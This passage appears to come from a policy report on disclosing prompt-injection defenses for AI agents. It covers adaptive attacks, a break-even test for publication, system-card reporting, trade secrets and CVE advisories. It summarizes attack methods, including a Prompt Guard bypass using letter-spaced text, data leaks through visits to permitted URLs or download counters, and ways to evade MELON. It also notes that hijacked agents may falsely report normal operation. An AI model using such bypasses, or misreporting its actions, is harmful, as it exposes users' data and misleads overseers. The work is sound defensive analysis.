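The human contestants beat every challenge without knowing whether a defense was present or which model they were attacking. However, they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, which a real attacker normally can't. Nasr and colleagues gave the automated attackers more help. Those trained by trial and error received the method section of each defense's paper, and the search used against the detectors received each detector's confidence score after every try.

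MELON is the only defense for which the paper compares attacks made with and without full knowledge of the defense. On agents running Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded on 76% of tasks without information about how MELON worked and on 95% with MELON's paper and implementation. Keeping MELON secret would therefore have protected 24% of the tasks instead of 5%, which is a worthwhile gain but not enough to make a product safe.

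*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker much less information. Its automated attacker wasn't told which defense it faced, was told only whether each attack succeeded, and had six rounds to improve. Against agents running GPT-4o-mini, it still raised the success rate from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI. On Gemini 2.5 Flash it reached only 4.6% against PIGuard. These rates are well below the 71% in the earlier study, but secrecy can't explain the whole difference, because the models, the number of tries and the scoring also differed. The attacker also had a general description of the main families of defenses, taken from published research, and it would still have this if one product's design were kept secret.

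*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, provides the closest evidence on publishing an archive. It tested groups of AI agents that searched for injections together, with or without an archive of strategies that had worked before. The target was Gemini 3.8 Flash with its external guardrails switched off, and the attackers had 150 tries at each of 100 scenarios. The archive raised the success rate from 9% to 27% when the attackers also used Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only from 65% to 66% when they used the stronger Gemini 4 Argon.

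Shevlane and Dafoe predicted this pattern. The archive gave the weaker attacker strategies it would not have found itself, while the stronger one hardly needed them. In another run, the attackers started without an archive but could save each success for later scenarios. The stronger one then reached 95%, so an archive it built against this target helped it far more than the ready-made one. These results cover a single target without a detector, and the ready-made archive came from attacks on an older Gemini model. They suggest that publishing an archive helps attackers with weaker models most, and that withholding it will protect less as those attackers get better models.

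Hiding the agent's reasoning from the attacker helped somewhat. The weaker attacker succeeded in 39% of scenarios when it could read Gemini 3.8 Flash's reasoning and in 27% when it couldn't. For two older models, the difference was only two percentage points.

Secrecy also hurts defenders. Kurakin and colleagues wanted to compare their attacker with earlier ones, but found only one that was public and reproducible, because most researchers withhold their code for fear of misuse. The public attacker broke 2 of 80 scenarios, and a version of their own attacker broke 6. A company that tested its agent with only the public attacker could easily have overestimated the agent's safety.

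### Why publication costs a detector more

A detector's protection depends on attackers not knowing where it draws the line between attacks and ordinary text. Every published detail helps them find that line. The weights help most, because attackers could then make all of the 46 tries typically needed to get past PIGuard without the developer seeing them. Examples of caught messages locate the line less precisely, but they show attackers what to avoid.

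Rewording an attack doesn't help against a design-level defense that never judges the wording. An attacker who reads a paper about the email assistant's link rule can look for a programming mistake in it, or for a way to do harm without a link. Both weaknesses exist whether or not the paper is published, and the company can fix the mistake. A competitor can copy the rule from the paper within days, so publication helps defenders much more than attackers.

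Experiments support the distinction, although none has compared a published design-level defense with a secret one. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user left open. When the user let outside content determine the action, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list, attacks on GPT-4o-mini got past PIGuard 54% of the time. Three design-level defenses, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, kept the attack success rate to 11% or less on every type of task. Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 defenses they tested, but they left out defenses that plan all of an agent's actions before it reads any outside text, because attacks on those would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. Their result therefore doesn't extend to the designs that depend least on secrecy.

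Many design-level defenses still contain a model that makes judgments, and publishing the design shows attackers where it is. DRIFT uses one to decide whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, and adaptive attacks raised the success rate against DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini. Progent enforces fixed rules, but a language model writes them. Its creators attacked that model and reported success rates of roughly 0.5–4.2%. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), an independent test by LaunchSafe Research, targeted the same component. A developer can roughly estimate how much publication would help attackers from how much the defense depends on a model's reading of hostile text.

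Design-level defenses also make agents less useful, which limits how many other companies will adopt them after publication. DRIFT reduced the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed by 18 percentage points, while Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most 7 points. The detectors PIGuard and Protect AI also cut completed tasks, by a quarter to a half.

### A break-even test

For an item that helps both sides, such as the attack archive, the developer needs to compare quantities. A simple test is to publish if the hijacks prevented elsewhere exceed the extra hijacks at home:

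*operators using the item × attempts each one faces × fall in their success rate > attempts at home × rise in the home success rate*

Suppose that publishing the email assistant's archive would raise the attack success rate against it from 5% to 15%. With 10,000 attempts a month, that adds 1,000 hijacks. Suppose also that each other operator who trains a detector on the archive faces 1,000 attempts a month and cuts its own rate from 20% to 8%, which prevents 120 hijacks. Eight such operators would prevent 960 hijacks and nine would prevent 1,080, so publication would reduce the total number of hijacks if at least nine operators trained detectors on the archive.

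Publishing the link rule is much easier to justify. If it led to ten more hijacks a month of the publisher's own agents, preventing eleven a month at just one other operator would outweigh them.

The estimate has to compare both rates with what would have happened without publication. If attackers would soon have reached 10% against the email assistant on their own, the archive caused only 500 of the extra hijacks. The same correction applies to operators who would have improved anyway. The table changes one input at a time.

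| Change from the starting case | Extra hijacks at home | Prevented per operator | Operators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 120 | 9 |
| Home rate rises only to 6% | 100 | 120 | 1 |
| Home rate rises to 25% | 2,000 | 120 | 17 |
| Attackers would have reached 10% anyway | 500 | 120 | 5 |
| Operators would have reached 14% anyway | 1,000 | 60 | 17 |
| Operators improve only to 17% | 1,000 | 30 | 34 |
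| Each operator faces 5,000 attempts | 1,000 | 600 | 2 |

The operators' improvement is the most doubtful estimate. Their 8% has to hold after attackers have read the archive too, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign show that training on known attacks can hold up badly against new ones. A detector trained on the 2,000 messages might do very well on similar messages but hardly better than before against attackers who adapt. The row with 34 operators may be more accurate than the starting case.

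The result also depends on how long the damage and the benefit last. If the developer can retrain its detector and undo the damage in three months, while other operators benefit for a year, disclosure causes 3,000 hijacks at the developer and prevents 1,440 at each other operator, so three operators are enough for a net reduction. If the damage lasts all year and the benefit fades after three months, it takes 34 operators.

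The test also leaves out operators who never use the archive, though attackers can use it against them too. Suppose that for every operator who adopts the archive, another doesn't and suffers 50 more hijacks a month. Each pair then prevents a net total of only 70, and break-even rises to 15 adopters. If each adopter prevented only 30, every pair would suffer more hijacks than before, and publication wouldn't be worthwhile however many operators adopted the archive. Developers should therefore find out how many operators are likely to ignore the archive before they count those that will use it.

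The developer may prefer not to publish even when the test favors publishing. With nine operators, publishing causes 1,000 more hijacks a month among its own customers while preventing 1,080 among other companies' customers. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarizes a later article in which Swire treats the effects on security and competition as largely separate incentives. Here both give the company a reason not to publish, unless it can share the archive in confidence and avoid much of the harm to its own customers.

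### When the inputs are unknown

No developer knows these numbers, because attackers don't report what they have learned and nobody can count in advance how many companies will use an archive. If a company guesses the numbers, the calculation could make whatever it already wanted to do look justified.

But a developer doesn't need exact values to use a threshold. Suppose it estimates that the home rate would end up between 6% and 25%, and that each operator would prevent between 30 and 120 hijacks. The break-even point is then between one operator and 67. If a hundred companies are ready to use the archive and few others would be left exposed, the developer can publish without narrowing these estimates. If only three are interested, then even if each would prevent 120 hijacks, publishing prevents more hijacks than it causes only if the home rate rises by less than 3.6 percentage points. Between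 these cases, the answer depends on inputs that the developer should try to measure.

The developer can measure some of these quantities before publishing anything. It can give the archive to one team of testers, withhold it from an equally skilled team, and compare how often each succeeds against the email assistant, much as Kurakin and colleagues did with AI attackers. The test should include both weak and strong attackers. If the archive raises the success rate of weak attackers by 13 percentage points and that of strong attackers by one, and weak attackers send three quarters of the messages, the average rise is the ten points assumed above. If most attackers later switch to strong models, the average rise shrinks toward one point. A friendly competitor could also train its detector on half of the archive and have testers attack that detector. Neither experiment can measure how many real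 attackers would read the archive, so that number remains a guess.

Evidence from ordinary software offers limited guidance on how disclosure affects the timing of attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks began sooner and spread further among potential targets when flaws were disclosed in full than when disclosure was limited. An article on a London School of Economics blog reports the same pattern, but adds that the total number of attacks was about equal because attacks after full disclosure also ended sooner. This is probably because defenders installed countermeasures faster. A developer who looked only at the first month would therefore overestimate the harm of full disclosure. Attacks using detector bypasses may not end early in the same way, because these bypasses often have no lasting fix.

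Because publication can't be undone, uncertainty is a reason to run the experiments first. Waiting also does harm, which the same test can estimate. If 20 operators are ready to use the archive and the starting figures are correct, each month of delay results in a net 1,400 more hijacks.

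## Choosing how much of a defense to publish

A developer can publish a defense in more or less detail, although the break-even test treats an item as either public or secret. The developer can publish only the general principle, or add the architecture, the test results, the code, the weights and thresholds, and the training data. Most of these additions save other defenders work, though test results mainly help them compare defenses. Attackers generally gain more from the added detail when the defense is a detector.

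### The principle and the architecture

OpenAI's March 2026 post on resisting prompt injection mostly describes general principles. OpenAI's engineers look for pairs of sources and sinks. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as an incoming email. A sink is an action that becomes dangerous under that influence, such as sending data to a third party. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so the company caps refunds rather than relying on the worker to spot every lie. Another developer could search its own product for dangerous source-sink pairs. An attacker would learn only that OpenAI guards the sinks, which they could also learn from a few failed attempts.

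OpenAI was less open about results. It wrote that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses, and that the link check is rarely needed, but it gave no rate for either. It did publish most of the office-style email that had worked in half of its trials, but removed the destination address.

Publishing a defense's architecture, meaning its parts and what passes between them, lets a competent team rebuild it. It also shows attackers where to look for gaps, although they may already know some of this. Johann Rehberger, who writes Embrace The Red and found the early bypasses of OpenAI's link check, guessed in 2023 that ChatGPT was looking up addresses in Bing's search index. Although he had the wrong index, he was roughly right about how the check worked, more than two years before OpenAI explained it.

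OpenAI acknowledges in its technical paper on the check that an attacker can still get data out slowly. The hijacked agent opens a series of addresses that are already in the index, each standing for one character, so a ten-digit phone number takes ten visits. Because Rehberger had described this trick in 2023, OpenAI could give defenders an accurate account of what the check doesn't cover without helping attackers much. In response, Rehberger suggested that the system either store each page for a few minutes, so that repeat visits never reach the site, or refuse to open the same address twice in a session. He expects either change to make the trick harder, though some data could still leak.

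Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), working mainly at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, published a more ambitious architecture called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a user asks an agent to forward the latest invoice to their accountant. CaMeL handles the request in stages:

1. A privileged model, which sees the request but no outside text, writes a short program that finds the invoice, looks up the accountant's address and sends the message.
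2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the emails and returns only the values the program needs.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from and who may see it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks those labels against a security policy, and it can stop or ask the user.

In CaMeL, a planted instruction can make the quarantined model return the wrong invoice, but it can't add a step to the program. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with a provable security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Debenedetti and colleagues also published CaMeL's weaknesses. Somebody has to write the policies, users may tire of approving actions, and small amounts of information can leak through the program's visible behavior. Attackers who read about the design and its weaknesses still face the same limits on what a planted instruction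 can do.

### Test results

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes how the company tests Gemini models with automated attackers. These run continually against past, current and upcoming versions and adjust their injections according to what works. Google then uses successful attacks to train the model. The company found that a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to hijack. Google keeps Gemini's weights private, so other developers can copy the testing method but can't reproduce the training on Gemini.

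Most results now appear in system cards, in which AI companies describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests the model resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23%, averaged over single attempts. It also reports a test by the security company Gray Swan, which used 1,810 attacks from its public arena. An attacker with 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

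The number of attempts explains only part of the gap between these results. At the internal failure rate of 0.21%, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. To reach 8.5%, Gray Swan's attacks must have succeeded at least 0.6% of the time each, nearly three times as often as OpenAI's. A customer who saw only the internal figure would have underestimated how well outsiders' attacks already worked.

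The choice of headline figure can mislead too. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduced a model trained to write attacks and reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of that model's direct injections. In a direct injection the user tries to override the developer's instructions, whereas hijacking comes from indirect injections in outside content. For several indirect tests, OpenAI said only that accuracy was above 97%, so the failure rate could be up to 60 times the headline figure. OpenAI added fuller results to the GPT-5.6 card on August 3, at least 19 days after Sol's release. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that the update showed higher failure rates for attacks through tools and outside content.

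OpenAI has also retired two older injection tests because recent models pass nearly everything in them. Customers learn little from a test that every model passes, but dropping it makes progress harder to follow from one card to the next.

The summary of Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, says that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that Anthropic reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Both accounts can be right, because a model may improve on one test and do worse on another. The CAISS researchers found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and consider the problem industry-wide.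 They could make this criticism because Anthropic had published the weaker results in the card.

In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark. Both companies have since released newer models. The cards for these models report how often attacks succeed, but neither company releases the attack-writing models or safeguards behind its results. Attackers could use the rates to pick the weakest product, but this probably saves them little effort, since they could also find it by sending the same message to several products.

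### Code, weights and thresholds

Google released CaMeL's code with a warning that it was a research project, probably contained bugs and might not be secure. A company that wants to use CaMeL can start from a working interpreter, which saves far more time than a paper does. Attackers can search the code for mistakes, but so can its users, and anyone who maintains a copy can fix the mistakes found.

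A detector's code is less useful to defenders without its weights. It may still help attackers, who can train an imitation on public data, practice getting messages past it and hope the same messages also pass the original.

Meta went further in July 2024 and released the weights of Prompt Guard, a detector small enough to run cheaply. Companies could use it without paying for a service or sending their customers' mail to another firm. Within about a week, Aman Priyanshu of the security company Robust Intelligence found a way past it. He compared its weights with those of the public model Meta had started from and saw that training had hardly changed the weights for single letters. The detector therefore classified messages broken up into separate letters as harmless, and the share of attacks that got through rose from under 3% to nearly 100%.

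Odd spacing is an old way around filters, so attackers might have found this by trial and error, but Priyanshu learned where to look from the weights. The weights also let an outsider find the problem early and explain its cause. To resist such tricks, Meta changed how the next version, Prompt Guard 2, splits up text. The company described the kinds of training data it had used but did not release the full set.

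Keeping a detector's weights private doesn't make it strong. Google's Model Armor, which customers can use only as a service, resisted Nasr and colleagues' search barely longer than Prompt Guard did. But the search had access to both detectors' scores, which a company can hide from real attackers.

A detector's blocking threshold is most useful to an attacker who can see a risk score in the product but can't run the detector. By comparing the score with the threshold, they can see exactly how much more rewording a message needs. An attacker who has the weights hardly needs the threshold, because they can run the detector themselves and lower a message's score as far as possible. One who can't see the scores of individual messages gains almost nothing from knowing the threshold, so a developer that wants to keep it secret should stop showing scores as well.

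### Training data and models that write attacks

Publishing a detector's training data lets attackers see which attacks it includes and which it leaves out. Defenders can use the data to train a detector of a different design, which they can't easily do with weights. Researchers can also check whether a detector did well on a test because the test messages were in its training data. For an email product, the data includes ordinary mail as well as attacks, and the company may have no right to publish either.

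OpenAI can produce new training data with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a failure, such as a successful injection, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. In a copy of an earlier public competition, it found working attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

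OpenAI published this outline and the results but keeps GPT-Red itself inside the company, so that attackers can't use the abilities it trained into the model. This reason is convincing, because a ready-made archive helped the weaker attacker most in Kurakin and colleagues' experiment, and a ready-made attacker would probably help weaker attackers even more. But a small company that sells an email agent can't test it with GPT-Red, and nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the internal tests reported in its system cards.

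OpenAI did publish one type of attack found by an early version of GPT-Red, called "Fake Chain-of-Thought". It succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol, so by the time OpenAI disclosed it, the company's newest model resisted most attempts. Other companies then knew what to test for, though their models may still have been vulnerable.

### Reasons to withhold

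Keeping a defense secret can delay attackers. Rehberger, one persistent outsider, took at most a year to get past the early version of OpenAI's link check, which the company had not explained. Some attackers didn't need to get past it, because OpenAI had left it out of its macOS and iOS apps. The company strengthened the check around August 2025 and explained it in January 2026. Whatever OpenAI's reasons for this order, other developers could follow it by keeping a weak version secret while they build one that still works after it is published.

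Some defenses depend on attackers not knowing how they work. MELON, one of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked, runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction probably came from the outside text, and MELON blocks the action. An attacker who knows about the second run can write an instruction that works only when the user's request is present. Explaining such a defense publicly makes it somewhat less useful, so a company that relies on one has good reason to say little about it until it has a better defense.

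A good detector also has commercial value. Training one takes data, staff and computing time, and a competitor who obtains the weights gets the result for free. This matters most to a company whose only product is the detector. Meta earns its money elsewhere and can afford to give one away. However, a developer who withholds a link rule to keep a lead over competitors isn't protecting anyone from hijacking, and companies should not present commercial reasons for secrecy as security reasons.

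### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, both from 2016, use roughly this definition. The owner doesn't have to register it, and the protection lasts as long as the secrecy does. The email assistant's company could protect its detector this way by limiting which employees can open the weights, encrypting the files and requiring partners to sign confidentiality agreements.

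The owner can sue someone who gets the secret through theft, bribery or a broken promise of confidentiality, but not a competitor who develops the same thing independently. The US act also permits reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it functions. A competitor who worked out an unpublished link rule by watching which addresses the agent opened would therefore usually be free to use it. Terms of use may forbid reverse engineering, however, which is a problem for outside testers.

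Owners lose trade secrets when the information becomes generally known, even if someone else is at fault. They can also lose them by telling people who have no duty of confidentiality, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). In 1999 a program that unlocked DVD encryption appeared online, and the industry body that licensed the encryption sued people who had posted copies. A California appeals court decided in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004) that a preliminary order against posting the program wasn't justified, because the information had probably spread too widely to remain a secret. A company whose detector weights leak could lose its trade secret the same way within days.

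Trade secret law protects a detector better against competitors and departing employees than against attackers. A criminal who buys stolen weights has already broken the law and is unlikely to be deterred by the threat of a lawsuit.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't check a claim about a defense they can't test. Nasr and colleagues were able to find that near-zero attack success rates didn't hold up largely because most of the twelve defenses were public and they could run them. Private tests can also contain ordinary mistakes. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software for evaluating that same model and to analyze the results. Customers have no way of finding out whether those results were wrong.

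Secrecy also leaves other developers to repeat mistakes. Rehberger reported the original data leak through web addresses to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. Microsoft fixed its chatbot that May with a standard browser setting that limits where a page can load images from. OpenAI was slower, and Rehberger counts dozens of similar flaws in AI products since then. Publishing OpenAI's link check in 2023 might not have prevented many of them, since Microsoft's remedy was already public and developers still didn't use it. The design would have been more useful to developers whose agents need to open links on their own, which is difficult with a fixed list of approved sites.

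The apps without the link check suggest that secrecy can also cause problems inside a company. Rehberger warns that some of OpenAI's developers may not know the check exists, a problem he has often seen in security work. A public paper is easier to find than an internal document, and customers who read it can ask why a product lacks the protection.

Users have the least information. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 showed that persistent attackers got past its defenses more than half the time, and VentureBeat notes that few customers could have learned such a figure from other companies, which published much less. When Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for people who don't program, it told them to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate an injection. Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, thought it unfair to expect this of non-programmers. A hijacked agent may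 also report that everything went normally. Publishing the attack success rate at least lets users decide not to connect the agent to a bank account or a mailbox containing medical letters.

### The email assistant

The company in the invented example can publish its link rule in full, including the code, because the rule doesn't depend on secrecy. It should also disclose the known gap, that a hijacked agent could spell out a secret through pages the rule allows, and describe any limit on repeat visits. If the company might want a patent, it should settle that before publishing the paper.

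A company can also publish its detector's success rates if it explains them. A claim such as "stops 95% of attacks" should come with the number of attempts, the period, the detector version and how the company counted attacks it didn't catch. The company should also give the odds that someone who sends many different messages will succeed, and report separately how often messages that pass the detector hijack the agent.

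Customers also need to know the false alarm rate. Suppose the assistant reads ten million ordinary messages a month and the detector wrongly blocks one in a thousand. It then blocks 10,000 ordinary messages, more than the 9,500 attacks it stops. Lowering the threshold would catch more attacks but also block more ordinary messages. A customer who knows both rates can judge whether the company has struck a sensible balance, even without knowing the threshold.

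The company should keep the threshold, scores and weights private for now. An attacker can open an account, send messages to it and see which ones the detector blocks, so the secret will lose value over time. The company can't prevent this, but it can slow it down by limiting new accounts and watching for anyone who sends many versions of one message.

A company that withholds its detector's threshold should set a review date at the outset, perhaps six months ahead, and write down what it expects secrecy to achieve. Before that date, it can give the threshold to one group of testers and withhold it from another. If both groups get past the detector about equally often, secrecy no longer protects the detector and the company can publish the threshold. If the informed group does much better, the company can keep the threshold secret for another fixed period and record the result. The company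 should hold the review early if the threshold leaks or a new detector uses a different one.

The weights should stay private even after the company publishes the threshold. An outside auditor under a confidentiality agreement could run the detector on fresh attacks and publish the rates. Customers would then have figures from someone other than the seller, and the company would keep its trade secret.

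## Reporting the attacks: fixes, CVE records and advisories

A developer can take months to decide whether to publish a detector's threshold, but has less time to respond to a working attack, because other people may already know about it and customers may be losing data. The developer needs to reproduce the attack, find its cause, limit the harm and warn the people at risk before it can sensibly decide whether the attack calls for a CVE record or an advisory.

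### Reproducing the attack and finding its cause

An exploit for an ordinary software flaw usually works every time under the same conditions, but a hijack may not, because a model's output varies from run to run. A few failed tests therefore prove very little. Suppose an email hijacks the invented assistant in one trial out of ten. A tester who tries it five times has a 59% chance of seeing no hijack, and needs 29 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The developer should therefore ask the finder for the exact message, the date, the account's settings and the number of tries.

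Testing without the model helps identify the cause of a successful attack. The tester assumes the attacker has already fooled the model and uses a script to request the harmful action directly. If the surrounding software should have blocked the action but allows it, the fault is in the code, and rewording the message makes no difference. If the software allows the action because a customer switched off a protection, the fault is in the settings. If the assistant is supposed to be able to take the action, such as replying to an email, only the model's judgment failed.

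Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, had a fault of the first kind. OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, reproduces Google's advisory. Users could give the agent a list of permitted commands, such as only "echo", which prints text. But in a mode that skips requests for approval, the agent ignored the list and would run any command. An attacker could then use prompt injection to take control of the machine, but the mistake was in the code that checked the list, and Google corrected it in version 0.39.1.

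Fixes need as much testing as attacks do. If a message fails in all 100 trials against the retrained email assistant, it could still succeed about 3% of the time. The tester should also try new messages built on the same idea. If those still work, the developer has blocked one message without fixing the weakness.

### Limiting the harm and warning people

A developer can often limit the harm before it understands the cause by switching off the tool that the attacker used or requiring the user to approve each use. It should also replace any passwords or keys the agent could have read, because an attacker who copied them could still use them after the fix. The developer can then search the logs for earlier uses of the same attack to find out which customers have lost data. Those customers need a private warning immediately, even if the public advisory has to wait for a fix.

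The developer should also contact its model supplier and the makers of similar agents, since an attack on one agent often works on others. They need to know the planned publication date and how much they may tell their own customers. A finder who has tested several products should tell each vendor about the others, so one company's early announcement doesn't surprise the rest.

In its CVE assignment policy, dated November 20, OpenAI (2025) says it aims to acknowledge a report within three business days. It then asks the finder to keep the details secret until the company has a solution or "sufficient mitigation", after which the two agree on a disclosure date. Allowing for mitigation makes sense for hijacking, where a complete solution may never be found, but OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient and sets itself no deadline for a solution or mitigation.

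### What CVE records and advisories contain

CVE records hold much more today than they did in 1999, as the CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026) shows. It covers a flaw in Anthropic's coding agent, numbered CVE-2026-54316. Claude Code could fetch anything from huggingface.co, a site where people share AI models, without asking the user. That included files an attacker had put there. The site counts downloads, so a hijacked agent could spell out a secret through its choice of files, and the attacker could read it from the counters. (Rehberger's way around OpenAI's link check used visits to permitted pages in much the same manner.)

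The record lists the affected versions, from 0.2.54 up to but not including 2.1.163, and links to Anthropic's advisory. It classifies the flaw under three types of weakness and rates its severity at 6.0 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines how easily an attacker can reach the flaw with how much damage they can do. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added that it knew of no exploitation and judged that attackers couldn't readily automate the attack.

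CVSS has no field for an attack's success rate, so an injection that works once in 200 tries can receive the same score as one that works almost every time. A developer who publishes a CVE record for a hijack should therefore include in the advisory the success rate and the number of tries used to measure it.

An advisory can tell users how to protect themselves without printing a working injection. Google's advisory for Gemini CLI, dated April 24, 2026, covers the ignored command list and a second flaw. When the agent ran unattended, it trusted the configuration files in whatever folder it was given, including folders that strangers had submitted. Google explains which users are at risk, names the fixed versions and warns that the update may break existing automated jobs. Users whose jobs handle only trusted material can set one variable to restore the old behavior. Google tells everyone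 else to follow its guide to securing the job first.

Some notices give much less detail. In its record for a prompt injection flaw in the Edge browser for iPhones, Microsoft wrote a single sentence of description, saying only that an attacker could "perform spoofing over a network". Users can see that they need to update, but developers of other browsers can't tell what to check. By contrast, the Eclipse Foundation described a flaw in its programming tool Theia in enough detail for any developer of a coding agent to test for it. It explained that Theia put file and folder names into the model's prompt, where a stranger's file name could act as an instruction.

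### The category for prompt injection

Both of those records cite CWE-1427, an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of the kinds of mistakes that cause flaws. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in another public vulnerability database, says a product has this weakness if it builds prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from telling that data apart from the developer's instructions.

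Read literally, the definition fits nearly every agent, because no known way of building a prompt lets a model make the distinction reliably. David C explained this in his comparison with SQL injection. So whether an attack falls into the category doesn't determine whether it deserves a record.

GCVE listed only 19 records in the category by mid-October 2026, although the CVE catalog gained more than 18,000 records of all kinds in the first three and a half months of that year. Several of the 19 concern mistakes that a programmer can correct. In a set of agent tools from Amazon, an attacker could use one tool to turn off another tool's request for human consent. A small calculator service ran mathematical expressions as program code. GitLab, which makes software for managing code, fixed a flaw that could have made an agent run commands as another user. In each case, the company or author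 could name a version that fixed the problem.

Many hijacking flaws are also filed outside CWE-1427. The Claude Code flaw is filed under the categories for overly permissive lists, exposure of sensitive information and covert channels, so a count based on a search for CWE-1427 would omit it.

### Who issues the numbers

Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can issue a CVE number, and only within its agreed scope. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and GitLab issue numbers for their own products. GitHub issued the one for Claude Code. Some security companies number flaws in other people's software, so a flaw can get a number even if the vendor doesn't respond. Noma Security's attack on Context7, a service that supplies documentation to coding agents, became public on March 5, 2026, and VulnCheck, a security company, published a CVE record for it on August 18. A record can also be published before there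 is a fix. VulnCheck's record for a flaw in the media program MoviePilot lists every version up to 3.1.5 as affected and names no fixed version.

OpenAI can assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own products, but its policy limits which flaws qualify. It generally assigns numbers for software it distributes, but not for flaws on its own servers. The flaw must also be exploitable and important. The policy covers only reports from outsiders, so it excludes attacks that OpenAI finds itself, such as those found using its attack-writing model GPT-Red. GitLab has no such limit, and credited one of its own employees with finding the flaw described above.

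OpenAI also excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", and gives jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses as examples. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to break its own rules. OpenAI doesn't say whether the exclusion covers prompt injection. A programming mistake that let a hijacked copy of its coding agent leak files should qualify for a CVE number, because it threatens the confidentiality of data and users would have to update. An attack that only uses the text of an email to get ChatGPT to send something could be excluded both as model behavior and as a problem on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI invites reports of safety issues through other channels, but those reports don't lead to public CVE records.

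Anthropic became a CVE numbering authority on July 28, 2026, according to *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). The effect on hijacking depends on which software its authority covers. If that includes Anthropic's own products, it can number the next Claude Code flaw itself instead of relying on GitHub, as it did before. But Callahan describes Anthropic as assigning numbers "at scale", which fits the many flaws its models find in other people's software better than the fewer flaws in its own.

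The CVE Program is testing rules for that kind of work in its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*. The pilot will run for six months and then have a formal review. Participating AI companies must provide reproducible evidence for each flaw, have a person validate it, and check for duplicates. They may not assign a CVE number to a flaw in a product whose maker is itself a CNA. If the maker isn't one, the AI company must offer it the choice of another CNA, and can assign the number and publish the record after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so. Participants must also notify the maker before any public disclosure and try to avoid exposing users to unpatched flaws, so a maker should normally have more than three days to prepare a fix.

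Under these rules, AI companies count as finders of flaws and don't have to report more about attacks on their own agents. The rules still matter to a small developer like the email assistant's company. If the company names an authority in its security policy, a participant in the pilot has to approach that authority first. If it names none, it could end up choosing one in the three days after an unexpected report.

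### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions by searching a user's work documents and messages. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* explains that an attacker could have used it to extract sensitive data from the user's connected services. "Zero-click" means the victim doesn't have to open or approve anything.

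According to *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a post on Norton's user forum, researchers at Aim Labs devised the attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw on its own servers in May. The CVE record, GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), shows that Microsoft reserved the number CVE-2025-32711 on April 9 and published the record on June 11. The process took more than four months, but customers were already protected when the flaw became public.

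*CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 and describes it in one sentence as "AI command injection". According to SC Media, Microsoft stated in its disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to take any action.

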